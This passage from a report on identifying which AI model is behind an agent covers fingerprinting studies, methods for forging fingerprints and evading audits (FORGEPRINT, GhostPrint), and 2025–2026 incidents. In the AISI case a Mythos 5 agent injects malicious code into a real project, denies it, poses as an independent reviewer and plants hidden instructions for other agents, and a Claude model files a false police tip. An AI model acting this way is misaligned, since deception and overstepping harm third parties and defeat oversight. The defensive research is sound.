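The browsing studies watched agents doing ordinary tasks, but other researchers choose tasks that bring out differences between models. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this for developers who suspect that their supplier is secretly providing a different model from the one they pay for. Its system, LIDAR, gives a coding agent three small programming tasks, each in two versions. In one task, the agent runs some tests and then fixes a bug. In the second version, the first test run fails with a temporary error, and the agent might try again, look for the cause or start changing the code. The other two tasks test whether an agent checks its own work and what it does when a test contradicts its instructions.

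Models that fixed the same bug took different steps. In the researchers' example runs, DeepSeek V4-Pro edited the file and stopped. Kimi K2.7 reread the file after editing it, while MiniMax M3 looked for related tests and ran them.

In three harnesses, LIDAR identified the right model out of 24 in 91, 99 and 96 per cent of attempts. However, the researchers had collected 15 reference samples per model separately for each harness. LIDAR also requires the developer to choose the harness and watch it from the inside. The victim of a break-in can do neither, and the researchers have not tested LIDAR on an unknown harness.

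*AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tries to identify models by how they recover from errors. Its auditor asks an agent to copy awkward strings, some containing invisible characters, into a tool that accepts only strictly formatted input. Models divide text into tokens differently, so a string that suits one model can lead another to produce a badly formatted command. The tool rejects the command and the agent tries to repair it. For each model, the researchers estimated how likely each kind of repair was to follow another, and then looked for the model that best explained a new sequence of repairs.

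The order of the repairs was essential. The smaller and larger versions of Llama 3 divide text in the same way, so they made the same initial errors, and those errors alone distinguished them no better than chance. The smaller version often cut the string short and failed again, while the larger one more often corrected the formatting. With the repairs included, accuracy on this pair rose to 93 per cent. Across all six models, accuracy was 96 per cent after 50 strings but only 65 per cent after one. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and all ran in the same harness. Software that corrected the strings' formatting before they reached the tool would remove many of the errors on which the method relies.

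A website can also set a test. *CAPTA*, by Yan, Huang and Duan (2026), presents it as a CAPTCHA, the kind of puzzle websites use to keep out automated visitors. The questions have several acceptable answers, and models have strong preferences among them. When asked 20 times to pick a colour of the rainbow, DeepSeek-V4-Flash always chose red and Claude Sonnet 5 always chose blue.

Each answer shifts the odds, as the matches in the electricity company's example did. If one model answers red nine times in ten and another does so one time in ten, a red answer favours the first by 9 to 1. A second answer that favours it equally raises the odds to 81 to 1, if the answers are independent. With ten questions, CAPTA identified the right model out of 25 in 99 per cent of trials.

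These preferences seem to depend less on the harness than clicks and pauses do. The researchers tested every combination of seven models and four agents, including OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, and identified the model 99.7 per cent of the time from 30 answers. That is encouraging for anyone who cannot know which harness a visitor is using, although the test included only seven models.

### Agents that attack

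An agent that is breaking into a computer has little reason to answer questions about which model it runs on, so *Say Shibboleth* describes decoys that require the attacker to reveal identifying information as it works. One decoy holds false credentials and releases them only after the attacker has named its model and written some routine paperwork, such as a log entry for a planned change. The paperwork gives the defender a sample of the model's prose. The researchers ran 15 models in several harnesses and gave them seven kinds of offensive task, from finding weaknesses to keeping access after a password change.

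They combined the name the agent gave with a comparison of its writing against samples from each model. On the two decoys that collected both, this method identified the right model in 90 to 92 per cent of runs, even when the harness or the kind of task was new to the classifier. Most of the success came from agents naming themselves truthfully. The names alone were right in 84 to 90 per cent of runs, while the writing alone was right in 36 to 54 per cent.

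The declarations needed careful reading because agents often gave several names. On one decoy, 13 of the 15 models claimed at some point to be Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was no longer in service. The researchers therefore listed the commonly borrowed names and took the first plausible name not on the list.

This worked surprisingly well, given that only 20 of 250 answers were exactly right when Yan and colleagues simply asked 25 models what they were. The agents may have known more than the bare models because a harness can tell a model its name. The way of asking also mattered. In a smaller comparison, the decoy that required a model name to connect obtained the right one in 14 of 15 runs. A decoy that used hidden instructions to ask for the name never obtained it in 30 runs, and every agent recognised those instructions as an attempt to manipulate it.

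A small deployment on the internet has recorded real attacks, and the decoys identified one attacker as DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness. The researchers had tested neither the model nor the harness, so this identification presumably depended on what the agent declared.

### Models missing from the list

All the accuracy figures so far come from closed-set tests, in which every sample comes from a model the classifier has seen. Open-set tests also include samples from unfamiliar models, which defenders cannot avoid because new models appear every month.

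Lugoloobi and colleagues left one model at a time out of the set the classifier knew. They then measured how often the classifier rated a session from the missing model as less familiar than a session from a known one, where 50 per cent is no better than chance. Most results were above 60 per cent, and the best was 84. Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to recognise when the classifier knew it, scored between 38 and 47 per cent on three of the four sets of tasks. On those three sets, the classifier rated its sessions as more familiar than those of known models more often than not. A model that is easy to recognise in a closed-set test can therefore be mistaken for another model when the classifier doesn't know it.

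LIDAR did better, but it still lost much of its accuracy when some samples came from unknown models. Its developers gave it references for 16 models and tested it on those and four others. It correctly named 71 to 76 per cent of the samples from known models, compared with 91 to 99 per cent in the closed-set tests, and wrongly accepted 12 to 15 per cent of the samples from unknown ones. A stricter setting cut wrong acceptances to 2.5 per cent, but LIDAR then named only 59 per cent of the known samples. The malware classifiers likewise could make fewer mistakes only by leaving more samples unnamed.

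### Disguises the tests did not include

An imitator deliberately resembles a known model, whereas an unfamiliar model may do so by accident. The table covers the five studies that tried to identify models and compares them on the points that matter for imitation. It omits the study by Kang and colleagues, which identified whole agents.

| Study | Models | How it gets evidence | Accuracy or F1 on known models | Tested on unknown models | Disguises tested |
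|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | 14 | Watches ordinary browsing | 73–79% on average | Yes, with weak results | Random pauses; a standard browsing procedure |
| Wang and colleagues (LIDAR) | 24 | Sets coding tasks | 91–99% | Yes, about 80% on a balanced measure | Concealing the model's name; altering its final replies |
| Zhao and colleagues | 6 | Provokes errors | 96% | No | Claiming to be GPT-4o |
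| Yan and colleagues | 25 | Asks multiple-choice questions | 99% | Yes | None in the paper's overview of its tests |
| *Say Shibboleth* | 15 | Requires names and paperwork from attackers | 90–92% | Only in the small internet deployment | Giving a false name |

Some of these disguises hide or falsify a model's name, and others make its behaviour or replies less distinctive. None of them made an agent act like a particular other model.

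When Lugoloobi and colleagues inserted random pauses between agents' actions, the F1 of a classifier trained on ordinary sessions dropped sharply. After retraining on sessions with pauses, the classifier largely recovered by relying more on what the agents did, such as where they clicked. Giving four models the same step-by-step browsing procedure had a similar effect, with F1 falling from 92 to 44 per cent and rising to 96 after retraining. Retraining helped because the models still behaved differently under the same disguise. Instead of random pauses, an imitator would choose pauses that matched a particular slower model. A faster model would be harder to copy, because an agent can always wait longer but cannot easily decide sooner.

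In the *AgentTrace* experiments, the substitute models claimed to be GPT-4o but still repaired errors in their own way. This is good evidence that the method works even when a model gives a false name, but the experiments did not test an agent that copies GPT-4o's repairs. Wang and colleagues note the same limitation in LIDAR and list deliberate imitation as future work.

*Say Shibboleth* comes closest to testing an impostor. The researchers told six models to give one of three false names, and the agents did so in 92 per cent of runs. The accuracy of identifying models by their declared names fell from 95 to 8 per cent, while accuracy based on their writing fell only from 81 to 77 per cent. The writing was easier to recognise here than in the main experiment, perhaps because these runs used fewer models and only one task. The researchers proposed accepting a declared name only if they held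 writing samples from that model, and otherwise relying on the writing. This raised the combined accuracy to 79 per cent.

The remedy worked because all three false names belonged to models outside the researchers' collection. If the agents had claimed to be one of the 15 models in it, the new rule would have accepted the false name. An attacker who wants to frame a user of a well-known model would choose one of those names. Checking the declared name against the writing every time would help, but only if the attacker did not imitate the writing too.

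### Why a perfect score says little about imitation

A closed-set test measures how well a classifier can tell apart models that are behaving normally. Even a score of 100 per cent does not show how hard it would be for one model to imitate another. Suppose two models always choose different colours when asked to pick one from the rainbow. That question separates them perfectly, yet an operator might need only a short instruction to make the first model choose the second one's colour.

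Forged matches can lower a defender's confidence here too. A perfect closed-set score means perfect recall and no accidental matches, at least for the models on the classifier's list. Even under those conditions, successful forgeries limited confidence in a match to 82 per cent in the electricity company's example. To calculate the real figure, a defender needs to know what share of attempted forgeries succeed, which researchers can measure only by trying to forge a model's fingerprint.

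## Forging an AI model's fingerprint

In 2026, two teams used models' written answers to measure how often a forged model fingerprint succeeds. One team rewrote finished text to look like another model's work. The other retrained weak models to pass for stronger ones when customers ran a check.

### Rewriting text to match another model

*Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task called targeted fingerprint transfer. A forger must rewrite one model's summary so that classifiers attribute it to another model of the forger's choice, without changing the content. Summaries suit this test because several models can summarise the same document, so their outputs differ mainly in style.

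Small commercial versions of Gemini, Claude, Grok and GPT summarised news stories, scientific papers, chat conversations and how-to guides. For each of these four types of text, the researchers trained four classifiers to recognise which model had written a summary. Three were adapted from the language models RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2, and the fourth used how often words and phrases appeared.

The forging system, FORGEPRINT, never had access to these classifiers, so it used a substitute classifier trained on summaries of other documents. A large language model tried out rewrites, the substitute scored them, and a much smaller model learned from the best ones to produce a forgery in a single attempt.

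| Domain | Classifiers' accuracy on untouched summaries | Hiding succeeded | Imitation succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| News stories | 86% | 90% | 70% |
| Scientific papers | 97% | 76% | 47% |
| Chat conversations | 76% | 88% | 58% |
| How-to guides | 85% | 90% | 67% |
| Average | 86% | 86% | 61% |

The best earlier rewriting method the researchers tried succeeded at imitation 33 per cent of the time. When FORGEPRINT misled a classifier, the classifier named the intended model about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if it had picked one of the three wrong names at random.

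Success depended much more on which model the forger imitated than on which had written the original. Forgeries of Claude succeeded 40 per cent of the time, compared with 64 to 70 per cent for the other three models. The Claude forgeries succeeded 70 per cent of the time on news but only 5 per cent on scientific papers. In one published example, Claude had summarised a physics paper under numbered headings with bullet points. FORGEPRINT's rewriting instructions came from news stories, so they may not have covered that layout.

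When the researchers gave the news classifiers a fifth possible answer, the open model Gemma, the forger's success rate fell from 70 to 41 per cent. Adding another open model, Qwen, had a similar effect, even on text that a Gemma model had rewritten, so the extra category seems to have caught rewritten text in general. But a larger version of the forger, trained further on summaries written by Gemma, succeeded 69 per cent of the time against the classifiers that included Gemma. The researchers did not retrain the classifiers on forged summaries, which is the obvious next step for a defender and had helped against forged program code.

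### How well the content survived

FORGEPRINT's rewrites scored 0.66 out of 1 on an automatic measure of agreement with the original document, about the same as those of an earlier method. In a stricter check, a separate language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, checked 720 rewrites by each system against the 60 news stories they summarised. It accepted only 37 per cent of FORGEPRINT's rewrites as faithful or nearly so, compared with 75 per cent of those by the larger model used to train FORGEPRINT.

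The larger model looks like the more dangerous forger once unfaithful rewrites count as failures. Its accepted rewrites misled the classifiers only 53 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the small model's, but far more of its rewrites were faithful. About 40 per cent of its attempts were therefore both faithful and convincing, compared with about 26 per cent of the small model's. These figures are rough because no person read the rewrites and nobody checked the judging model against human readers.

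Forging can still be very cheap. Yuan and colleagues estimate that an open model can write a thousand news summaries for 38 cents, and that disguising them adds about one cent on a rented consumer graphics card. A thousand summaries by Claude Opus 5 would cost $8.78 at list prices. The estimate leaves out the one-time cost of building the forger, and the experiments imitated smaller commercial models than Opus. In the researchers' tests, Gemma's disguised summaries passed as a commercial model's work 68 per cent of the time.

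### A weak model sold as a strong one

A company that sells access to a model can go further and alter the model itself. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, gave small open models a little extra training to make them resemble larger ones. They called the method GhostPrint and tried it against three tests that a suspicious customer might use:

- LLMmap asks a set of probing questions, such as which model is answering, and uses a classifier to choose among 52 models.
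- LLM-idiosyncrasies collects answers to ordinary questions, and a classifier decides between the weak model and the strong one.
- Model Equality Testing checks statistically whether the service's answers could have come from the same source as a set of genuine ones.

The attacker knew how each test worked and what kind of questions it used, but not the exact questions. Each cell in the table gives the weak model's result before and after the extra training, with the genuine strong model's result in brackets. The last column shows the share of school-level maths problems that each model solved.

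| Weak model and its target | Passed LLMmap | Passed LLM-idiosyncrasies | Passed Model Equality Testing | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B as Gemma 7B | 12% → 95% (92%) | 7% → 59% (99%) | 7% → 23% (100%) | 11% → 9% (50%) |
| Qwen2 1.5B as Qwen2 7B | 4% → 76% (81%) | 7% → 71% (99%) | 33% → 40% (97%) | 55% → 56% (73%) |
| Phi-3 mini as Phi-3 medium | 6% → 80% (91%) | 29% → 64% (77%) | 43% → 60% (97%) | 80% → 78% (86%) |

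GhostPrint almost defeated LLMmap, but its results against Model Equality Testing are much weaker evidence of successful forgery. Each of those figures comes from 30 trials, so the extra training added only two to five passes per model. The test also used only ten answers to a single question, which explains why a weak model without the extra training could pass 43 per cent of the time. A customer who collected more answers would probably have detected more of the substituted models.

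The disguise barely reduced the models' ability, with the largest drop on three standard benchmarks being about two percentage points. It didn't add any ability either, so the customer's best clue is that an impostor may perform worse than the model it imitates. A dozen maths problems would usually expose the disguised Gemma, which solves 9 per cent of such problems, while the model it imitates solves half. The disguised Phi-3 performs so similarly to its target that exposing it would take well over a hundred problems. The check works only on weaker models posing as stronger ones, because a strong model posing as a weaker one can give wrong answers on purpose.

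Imitating a model from another family was harder, at least against LLMmap. Gemma 2B never passed as Qwen2 7B, and Qwen2 1.5B passed as Gemma 7B 6 per cent of the time. Against LLM-idiosyncrasies, the same two disguises succeeded 95 and 97 per cent of the time. LLM-idiosyncrasies distinguishes between only two models, so any disguise that hides the weak model also makes it look like the strong one, whereas LLMmap could have named any of 50 other models.

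Because customers could run all three tests, Zhang and colleagues trained versions of each weak model to pass all of them. These versions passed LLMmap 77 to 86 per cent of the time, LLM-idiosyncrasies 51 to 58 per cent and Model Equality Testing 17 to 53 per cent. The main results are separate for each test, so the share of audits in which an impostor would pass all three could be much lower.

### Why a small change can be enough

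Zhang and colleagues also explain the weakness mathematically. A language model processes text by multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of numbers called matrices. A matrix's rank is the number of independent directions in its output. Suppose a matrix in the strong model has rank 100, its counterpart in the weak model has rank 60, and retraining with little compute can add at most 10. The two matrices must still differ in at least 30 directions, so some inputs will always give different results.

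An auditor who asks a few similar questions may never try those inputs, and a crude classifier may miss the difference even when it appears in the answers. Light retraining only has to remove the differences that the audit can detect. The proof covers a single matrix rather than a whole model. It helps explain why simple tests are vulnerable, but it cannot be used to predict how often a disguise will succeed.

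### Names that anyone can send

Forging a name takes much less work than forging a style. Each request for a web page includes a user-agent header that identifies the program making the request, and whoever runs the program can write anything there. Many websites publish a robots.txt file that lists which pages each named crawler may visit. A crawler that gives a false name can ignore the rules meant for it.

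Kang and colleagues cite a case in which the internet company Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of getting round such rules by posing as ordinary users. Perplexity disputed this, saying Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from an outside browser service for Perplexity's. Posing as an ordinary browser hides a crawler without framing anyone in particular. A crawler that gave a rival company's name would be imitating that rival, and a website might block the rival by mistake.

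Websites can compare the name with the rest of the request, much as Kaspersky compared the Rich header with the program it described. In the tests by Kang and colleagues, 93 per cent of requests from the AutoGen agent contained contradictory browser names. Most identified the browser as Microsoft Edge in one header and as an automated version of Chrome in another. Earlier researchers had caught bots whose headers named a browser but whose encrypted handshakes came from much simpler software. Published software can imitate another program's handshake, so this evidence can be forged too.

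Agents also give false model names without being told to lie, and did so at least once in 32 per cent of runs in the main experiment of *Say Shibboleth*. One agent running on Grok 4.6 first called itself GPT-4o. It used 41 different names over 123 attempts to connect and gave its real name once. The researchers suggest that such names may be common in the models' training data, or that developers may have trained some models on others' output. A defender who finds the wrong name in a log therefore has little reason to assume somebody planted it.

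### Forged watermarks

Some developers deliberately mark the text their models write. In a common design, a secret key selects certain words that the model uses slightly more often, and anyone with the key can test a text for the pattern. An attacker who works out part of the pattern can add it to text the model never wrote, making the developer appear responsible.

Yuan and colleagues cite two 2025 studies on such forgeries. One tried to build a watermark that resists both removal and forgery. The other, by Thibaud Gloaguen and colleagues, found that forgers who had learned a watermark from samples left statistical traces that a test could detect. That result covers the forging methods known at the time. Text watermarks are also of limited use against agents because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the mark may disappear when the model's reply becomes a command. Researchers have begun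 to embed marks in agents' choices of action instead.

### Models compared with human authors

The table compares these results with those of the earlier experiments on human authors. The studies used different tasks and tests, so only large differences between their results are meaningful.

| What the forger imitated | Study | Names the classifier could choose from | Imitation succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
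| A model's summaries | Yuan and colleagues | 4 | 61% |
| A larger model of the same family | Zhang and colleagues, against LLMmap | 52 | 76–95% |
| A larger model of another family | Zhang and colleagues, against LLMmap | 52 | 0–6% |
| A programmer, by hand | Simko and colleagues | 5 to 50 | 61–70% |
| A programmer, automatically | Quiring and colleagues | 204 | 69–81% |
| A reviewer's prose, using a language model | Gupta and Ishihara | Yes or no | 0–2.5% for five models; 32.5% for the sixth |

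Forging a model's style appears to be about as easy as forging a programmer's, and far easier than forging an individual person's prose. Much of the difference in prose is probably due to the number of samples available. For each domain, Yuan and colleagues trained their forger on 800 documents that all four models had summarised, while the models imitating Amazon reviewers had three reviews each. Anyone can also ask a public model for thousands more samples on any subject, whereas a person has written a limited amount.

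An attacker can also leave a model's fingerprint by using that model. The fingerprint will then be genuine, as OilRig's tools were when Turla used them. Anyone can download an open model and run it in private. For a commercial model, the attacker needs an account, which leaves records with the provider, and the model may refuse to help with an attack. Such refusals limited which commercial models *Say Shibboleth* could test, and the paper used Claude Opus 5 through membership of a special cyber programme. Forgery is therefore most useful to an attacker who runs an open model and wants investigators to look for a customer of a commercial one.

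### Forging a series of actions

An intruding agent leaves some text behind, but most of its traces are actions. A forger can revise text in private and release only the best version, but an agent's actions take effect immediately, and each result determines what it can sensibly do next. The agent has to keep up its disguise even when a password fails or a server stops responding, while still completing its task.

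Wang and colleagues tested a simple disguise, hiding model names in an agent's final reply and tidying its spacing. In one harness, the accuracy of Model Equality Testing in picking the right model out of six fell from 83 to 17 per cent. Their own system, LIDAR, remained at 100 per cent because it relies mainly on the agent's actions. The disguise left those actions unchanged, so the comparison doesn't show how hard they are to forge.

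Forging the habits that LIDAR relies on may be harder, because it draws on many small ones. The most important group of related habits supplied only 10 to 12 per cent of the evidence in a typical correct identification, so copying one or two habits would change little. But retraining a model on records of another model's work might shift many habits at once, as GhostPrint shifted a model's whole way of answering.

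A long series also gives a defender more chances to notice an imperfect copy. Suppose the electricity company tells model X from model Y by how often an agent checks its work after a step, which is 90 per cent of the time for X and 10 per cent for Y. An attacker tells Y to behave like X, and Y now checks 70 per cent of the time. After 20 steps it has checked about 14 times. If the steps are independent, a classifier that compares only X and Y will favour X by about 43 million to 1. The defender could still suspect a copy, because X itself would check 14 times or fewer in only about 1 per cent of such runs.

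The company will catch the forgery only if it asks both how well X fits and whether X fits better than Y. Four steps would not be enough, because X would miss at least one check in about a third of runs that short. If the attacker's model learned to check 90 per cent of the time, this habit would not reveal the forgery however long the agent worked.

None of the fingerprinting studies described earlier tested an agent that deliberately copied a particular model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues suggest that a future test should count how often their system accepts such an impostor and measure how well the impostor still does its work. The second measure matters because a disguise is no use to an attacker if it prevents the break-in.

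## Evidence that the imitator does not control

An attacker who imitates another group decides what investigators will find on the victim's computers. It has much less control over records that others keep, such as a hosting company's invoices or an AI provider's logs. To falsify those records, it would have to deceive or break into the organisation that keeps them. This can happen, but published reports about the other group don't help the attacker do it.

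### Watching the attacker instead of the victim

Investigators learn most when they can watch the attackers at work. In January 2018 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* and the television programme *Nieuwsuur* reported that the Dutch intelligence service AIVD had broken into the network of the Russian group APT29 in 2014. The AIVD had also gained access to a security camera near the group's room and could see who came and went. A government with that kind of access can check whether an attack in APT29's style really came from APT29's machines. Access to a group's attack servers alone would prove less, because another group may be using them, as Turla did with OilRig's.

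Police sometimes seize a gang's servers, and the records on them could expose a spy who had rented the gang's brand as cover, if the spy had been careless with names or payments. In February 2024 an international operation took over the servers of LockBit, a ransomware gang that lent its malware to customers, and Britain's National Crime Agency said it had identified 194 of those customers.

Payments can connect parts of an operation that an attacker wants to keep separate. According to the 2018 indictment over Guccifer 2.0, GRU officers used one pool of bitcoin to pay for a VPN account and a server in Malaysia. They logged in to Guccifer's Twitter account through the VPN, and the server hosted a website that published stolen emails. The persona's poor Romanian had raised doubts about who he was, and the payments linked him to the people running the rest of the operation.

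Courts can also compel companies to hand over records. When the FBI charged Park Jin Hyok, an alleged Lazarus programmer, in 2018, it drew on about 100 search warrants covering roughly 1,000 email and social media accounts. The makers of Olympic Destroyer, who copied a block of data from Lazarus's malware, could not have added years of messages to accounts held by American companies.

Outsiders can rarely check this evidence. An agency that explains how it watched a group will probably lose its access. Prosecutors keep most of their evidence for trial, and suspects in Russia or North Korea seldom face one. Outsiders can look for published details that agree with each other. For example, the launch time in the Olympic Destroyer indictment matched a compile time that Kaspersky had already published. They can also ask whether two governments reached the same conclusion separately, but governments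 seldom disclose whether one relied on the other's intelligence.

### From the model to the person responsible

A correct model fingerprint identifies the product behind an AI agent's actions, but a popular product has millions of users. To find the person responsible, investigators also need records that connect one action to one user. The table lists the main kinds.

| Record | Who keeps it | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
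|---|---|---|---|
| Account details and usage logs | The model's provider | Which account gave which instructions, and how the model responded | Someone may have stolen the account or opened it under a false name |
| Session records | The agent's operator | The task, the pages the agent read and the commands it issued | The operator can edit or delete them |
| Signed request | The website that receives it | Which operator's key signed the request | Someone may have stolen the key |
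| Delegated credential | The service that issues it | Whose permission the agent had, and for what | A hijacked agent still holds a valid credential |

Three cases from 2025 and 2026 show how much depends on the records in the first two rows.

### What Anthropic saw, and what it published

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation using its programming agent, Claude Code. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a ten-day investigation in which the company banned accounts as it found them, notified victims and worked with the authorities.

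Anthropic had evidence that no single victim had. Requests arrived at several operations per second, a rate no human could sustain. From this and other patterns, Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, including the use of stolen passwords and the choice of data to take. Anthropic could also read the operators' cover story, in which they told Claude that they worked for security companies and were carrying out defensive tests.

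Victims had much less evidence. The attackers relied mostly on freely available security tools, so an analyst comparing files with known malware would have found little distinctive. They also split the operation into small tasks that each looked legitimate, so even a provider needed to see many of them together to recognise an attack.

Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and called it Chinese and state-sponsored, but its report gives no grounds for that attribution. The report also omits network addresses, file fingerprints and domain names. Critics asked for these indicators of compromise, which companies such as Mandiant and CrowdStrike usually publish so that other organisations can search their own systems for them.

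The criticism is partly fair. Indicators would have let possible victims check for themselves, and independent companies might have confirmed parts of the story. But indicators would not have shown whether China was behind the campaign, since anyone can rent a server or download a free security tool. To judge that, outsiders would have needed to know how the operators registered and paid, when they worked, or how the campaign overlapped with earlier ones.

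A provider may have some of that information, but a careful imitator can fake part of it by using someone else's payment card or writing instructions in Chinese. Anthropic also acknowledged that it could see only how the operators used Claude, not what they did elsewhere. Its logs are therefore strong evidence of what the account holders asked for, but weaker evidence of which government they worked for.

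Providers now make many such judgements. The malware catalogue Malpedia lists 37 GTG labels under Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report.

### The reviewer who did not exist

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had agents attack a simulated network. It had deliberately given them internet access and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

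In the most serious sequence, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real software project on GitHub. It had wrongly concluded that the project was part of the exercise because the developer's email address used a domain that also appeared in records inside its test environment. It opened a GitHub account and proposed the change. When a stranger warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and used a second account to pose as an independent user who had reviewed the code.

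The stranger was Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), he did not realise that he was arguing with an AI, and he doubted his own conclusion when both accounts disagreed with him. He then ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that he was right. The project's developer rejected the change.

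From the outside, this looked like a human attacker with an accomplice, or perhaps one person with two accounts. The agent had used Tor, an anonymity network, so a network address would not have led back to the British government. If Demir had recognised the writing as Mythos 5's, he would still have had to work out which of the model's users was behind it. An agent also left instructions on GitHub for others attempting the same exercise, and later agents found and reused its accounts, so one account did not always mean one agent.

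AISI traced the activity through its own monitoring and transcripts. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes, found the proposed change on GitHub and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. They then searched the transcripts of all 122 runs, by computer and by hand, to find the agent's other actions. The agent had edited its earlier activity on GitHub to look harmless, but that did not change AISI's transcripts.

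Those transcripts also contained the agent's reasoning. According to a summary diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced by the software developer and blogger Willison (2026), the agent planned to post the fake endorsement a few minutes after its own reply "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". An outsider might have guessed this from the timing of the comments but could not have proved it.

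AISI was fortunate that the agent used Tor, because the alert was about the data's route. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to catch such behaviour during a test.

### An anonymous witness in Philadelphia

On 18 July, a week before the first of AISI's incidents, the Philadelphia police received a false online tip about an unsolved murder. Claude Haiku 4.5, a model that Anthropic sells to businesses and developers, had made it up during a test. The model claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the case page, and left the name and contact fields blank.

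Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. They did not prohibit submitting forms, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out.

The police had almost nothing to trace. A detective who read the tip carefully might have noticed that the case page contained no description for anyone to match, but would naturally have concluded that a member of the public was confused or lying. Even a perfect text classifier would have shown only that Claude wrote the tip, and a real witness might also use Claude to write one.

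The tip's notification email went to spam, and no detective saw it. Anthropic found the submission in its test logs on 28 September, while reviewing old transcripts, and told the police on 7 October. By then 81 days had passed. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that officers found the matching entry in their own records after meeting the company on 8 October. That match makes the account more credible to outsiders, because the police and Anthropic held separate records of the submission.

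Anthropic began its review in July with the cybersecurity tests and reached the lower-risk ones last, which explains much of the first 72 days of the delay. It says it then informed the police as soon as its technical review was complete. But it had shut down the test on the day it found the tip, nine days before it told the police, so it already knew enough to act. The police called the overall delay "unacceptable".

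Other organisations have also failed to notice AI agents on their systems. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, reports that Claude hacked three companies during testing and that two did not notice. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts to find such cases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*.

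### Order, hijacking or initiative

Suppose the electricity company discovers that an AI agent has copied all its customer records. The agent's operator may have ordered the theft. A third party may have hijacked the agent by hiding instructions in an email or web page it read. Or the operator may have asked only for a list of late payers, and the agent decided on its own to take everything.

The company's network logs could look identical in all these cases, and the model's fingerprint would be the same. A full record of the agent's session would differ, because it contains the task the operator gave it, everything the agent read and every command it issued, in order. Investigators can look for where the idea of copying all the records first appears. If it comes from an email that the agent opened halfway through, they should look for the sender.

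| Case | What the operator asked for | Where the harmful step originated | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign through Claude Code, 2025 | Break-ins, presented to Claude as defensive tests | The operators' instructions | Whom the operators worked for |
| AISI test, 2026 | An attack on a simulated network | The agent's own plan | Whether the agent understood that its targets were real |
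| Philadelphia tip, 2026 | Example tasks on random web pages | The agent's choice of task | Whether the model treated the text as a mere sample |

None of the three was a hijacking, but the agent in AISI's test tried to cause one by posting hidden instructions for other people's coding agents. If one of those agents had obeyed and attacked somebody else, the traces would have led to its owner, who had not ordered the attack. The owner's best defence would have been the session records, because they would have contained the planted text and the page it came from.

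An operator could also stage a hijacking of its own agent to escape blame. It would write hidden instructions, put them on a web page and send the agent there. Investigators who had only the session records would accuse whoever owned the page. To uncover the trick, they would need another company's records showing who created the page.

It is not always clear either whether an agent was following orders or acting on its own initiative. AISI never told its agents to deceive anyone, but it gave some of them the wrong prompt, which led them to believe that the exercise could not be solved within the rules. That may have pushed them towards extreme measures, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had the information they needed.

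In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic said that Claude seemed only to be producing example content for the task. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company blames most of the incidents it disclosed that day on "persistence", Claude's tendency to work around a restriction when it cannot finish a task. Persistence explains the tip poorly, because the instructions did not mention forms and so there was no restriction to work around. The bad drafting of those instructions explains the tip at least as well.

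With complete records, investigators can also rerun a session with one thing changed. Anthropic did this after its own incidents, editing a transcript to add clearer signs that the targets were real. Mythos 5 kept attacking, although it recognised that real harm had become more likely. Anthropic published the transcript so that others could test its analysis. AISI followed in October with an investigation of why Mythos 5 had attacked the software project.

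Anthropic's result makes it harder to blame such attacks entirely on a misunderstanding. However, a rerun shows only what a model tends to do, not what it treated as true in the original run. It also requires the exact instructions, files and model version, which outsiders rarely have.

Whether an operator ordered a false police tip or software sent it by itself matters legally. According to KSL's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website*, Pennsylvania law generally makes it a misdemeanour for "a person" to knowingly give the police a false report. An operator who ordered a false tip could fit that description. But Anthropic apparently learned of its model's tip only in September, and the law does not mention software that acts by itself.

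### Signing an agent's requests

The Philadelphia police could have identified the source much sooner if the request had carried a cryptographic signature. To sign requests, an operator uses two linked keys, keeping the private one secret and publishing the public one. Software that holds the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. The method is designed so that nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key, however many signed messages they have seen.

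Web Bot Auth, a proposed system for crawlers and agents, applies this to visits to websites. A signed visit works as follows.

1. The operator puts its public key at a standard address on its own website.
2. The agent's software signs a few details of each request, including the name of the site it is visiting and an expiry time. It sends the signature with the request.
3. The receiving site fetches the public key and checks that the signature fits the details it received.
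4. The site rejects the request if the signature has expired or does not fit. It can also reject a signature that it has seen before, in case someone has recorded and resent it.

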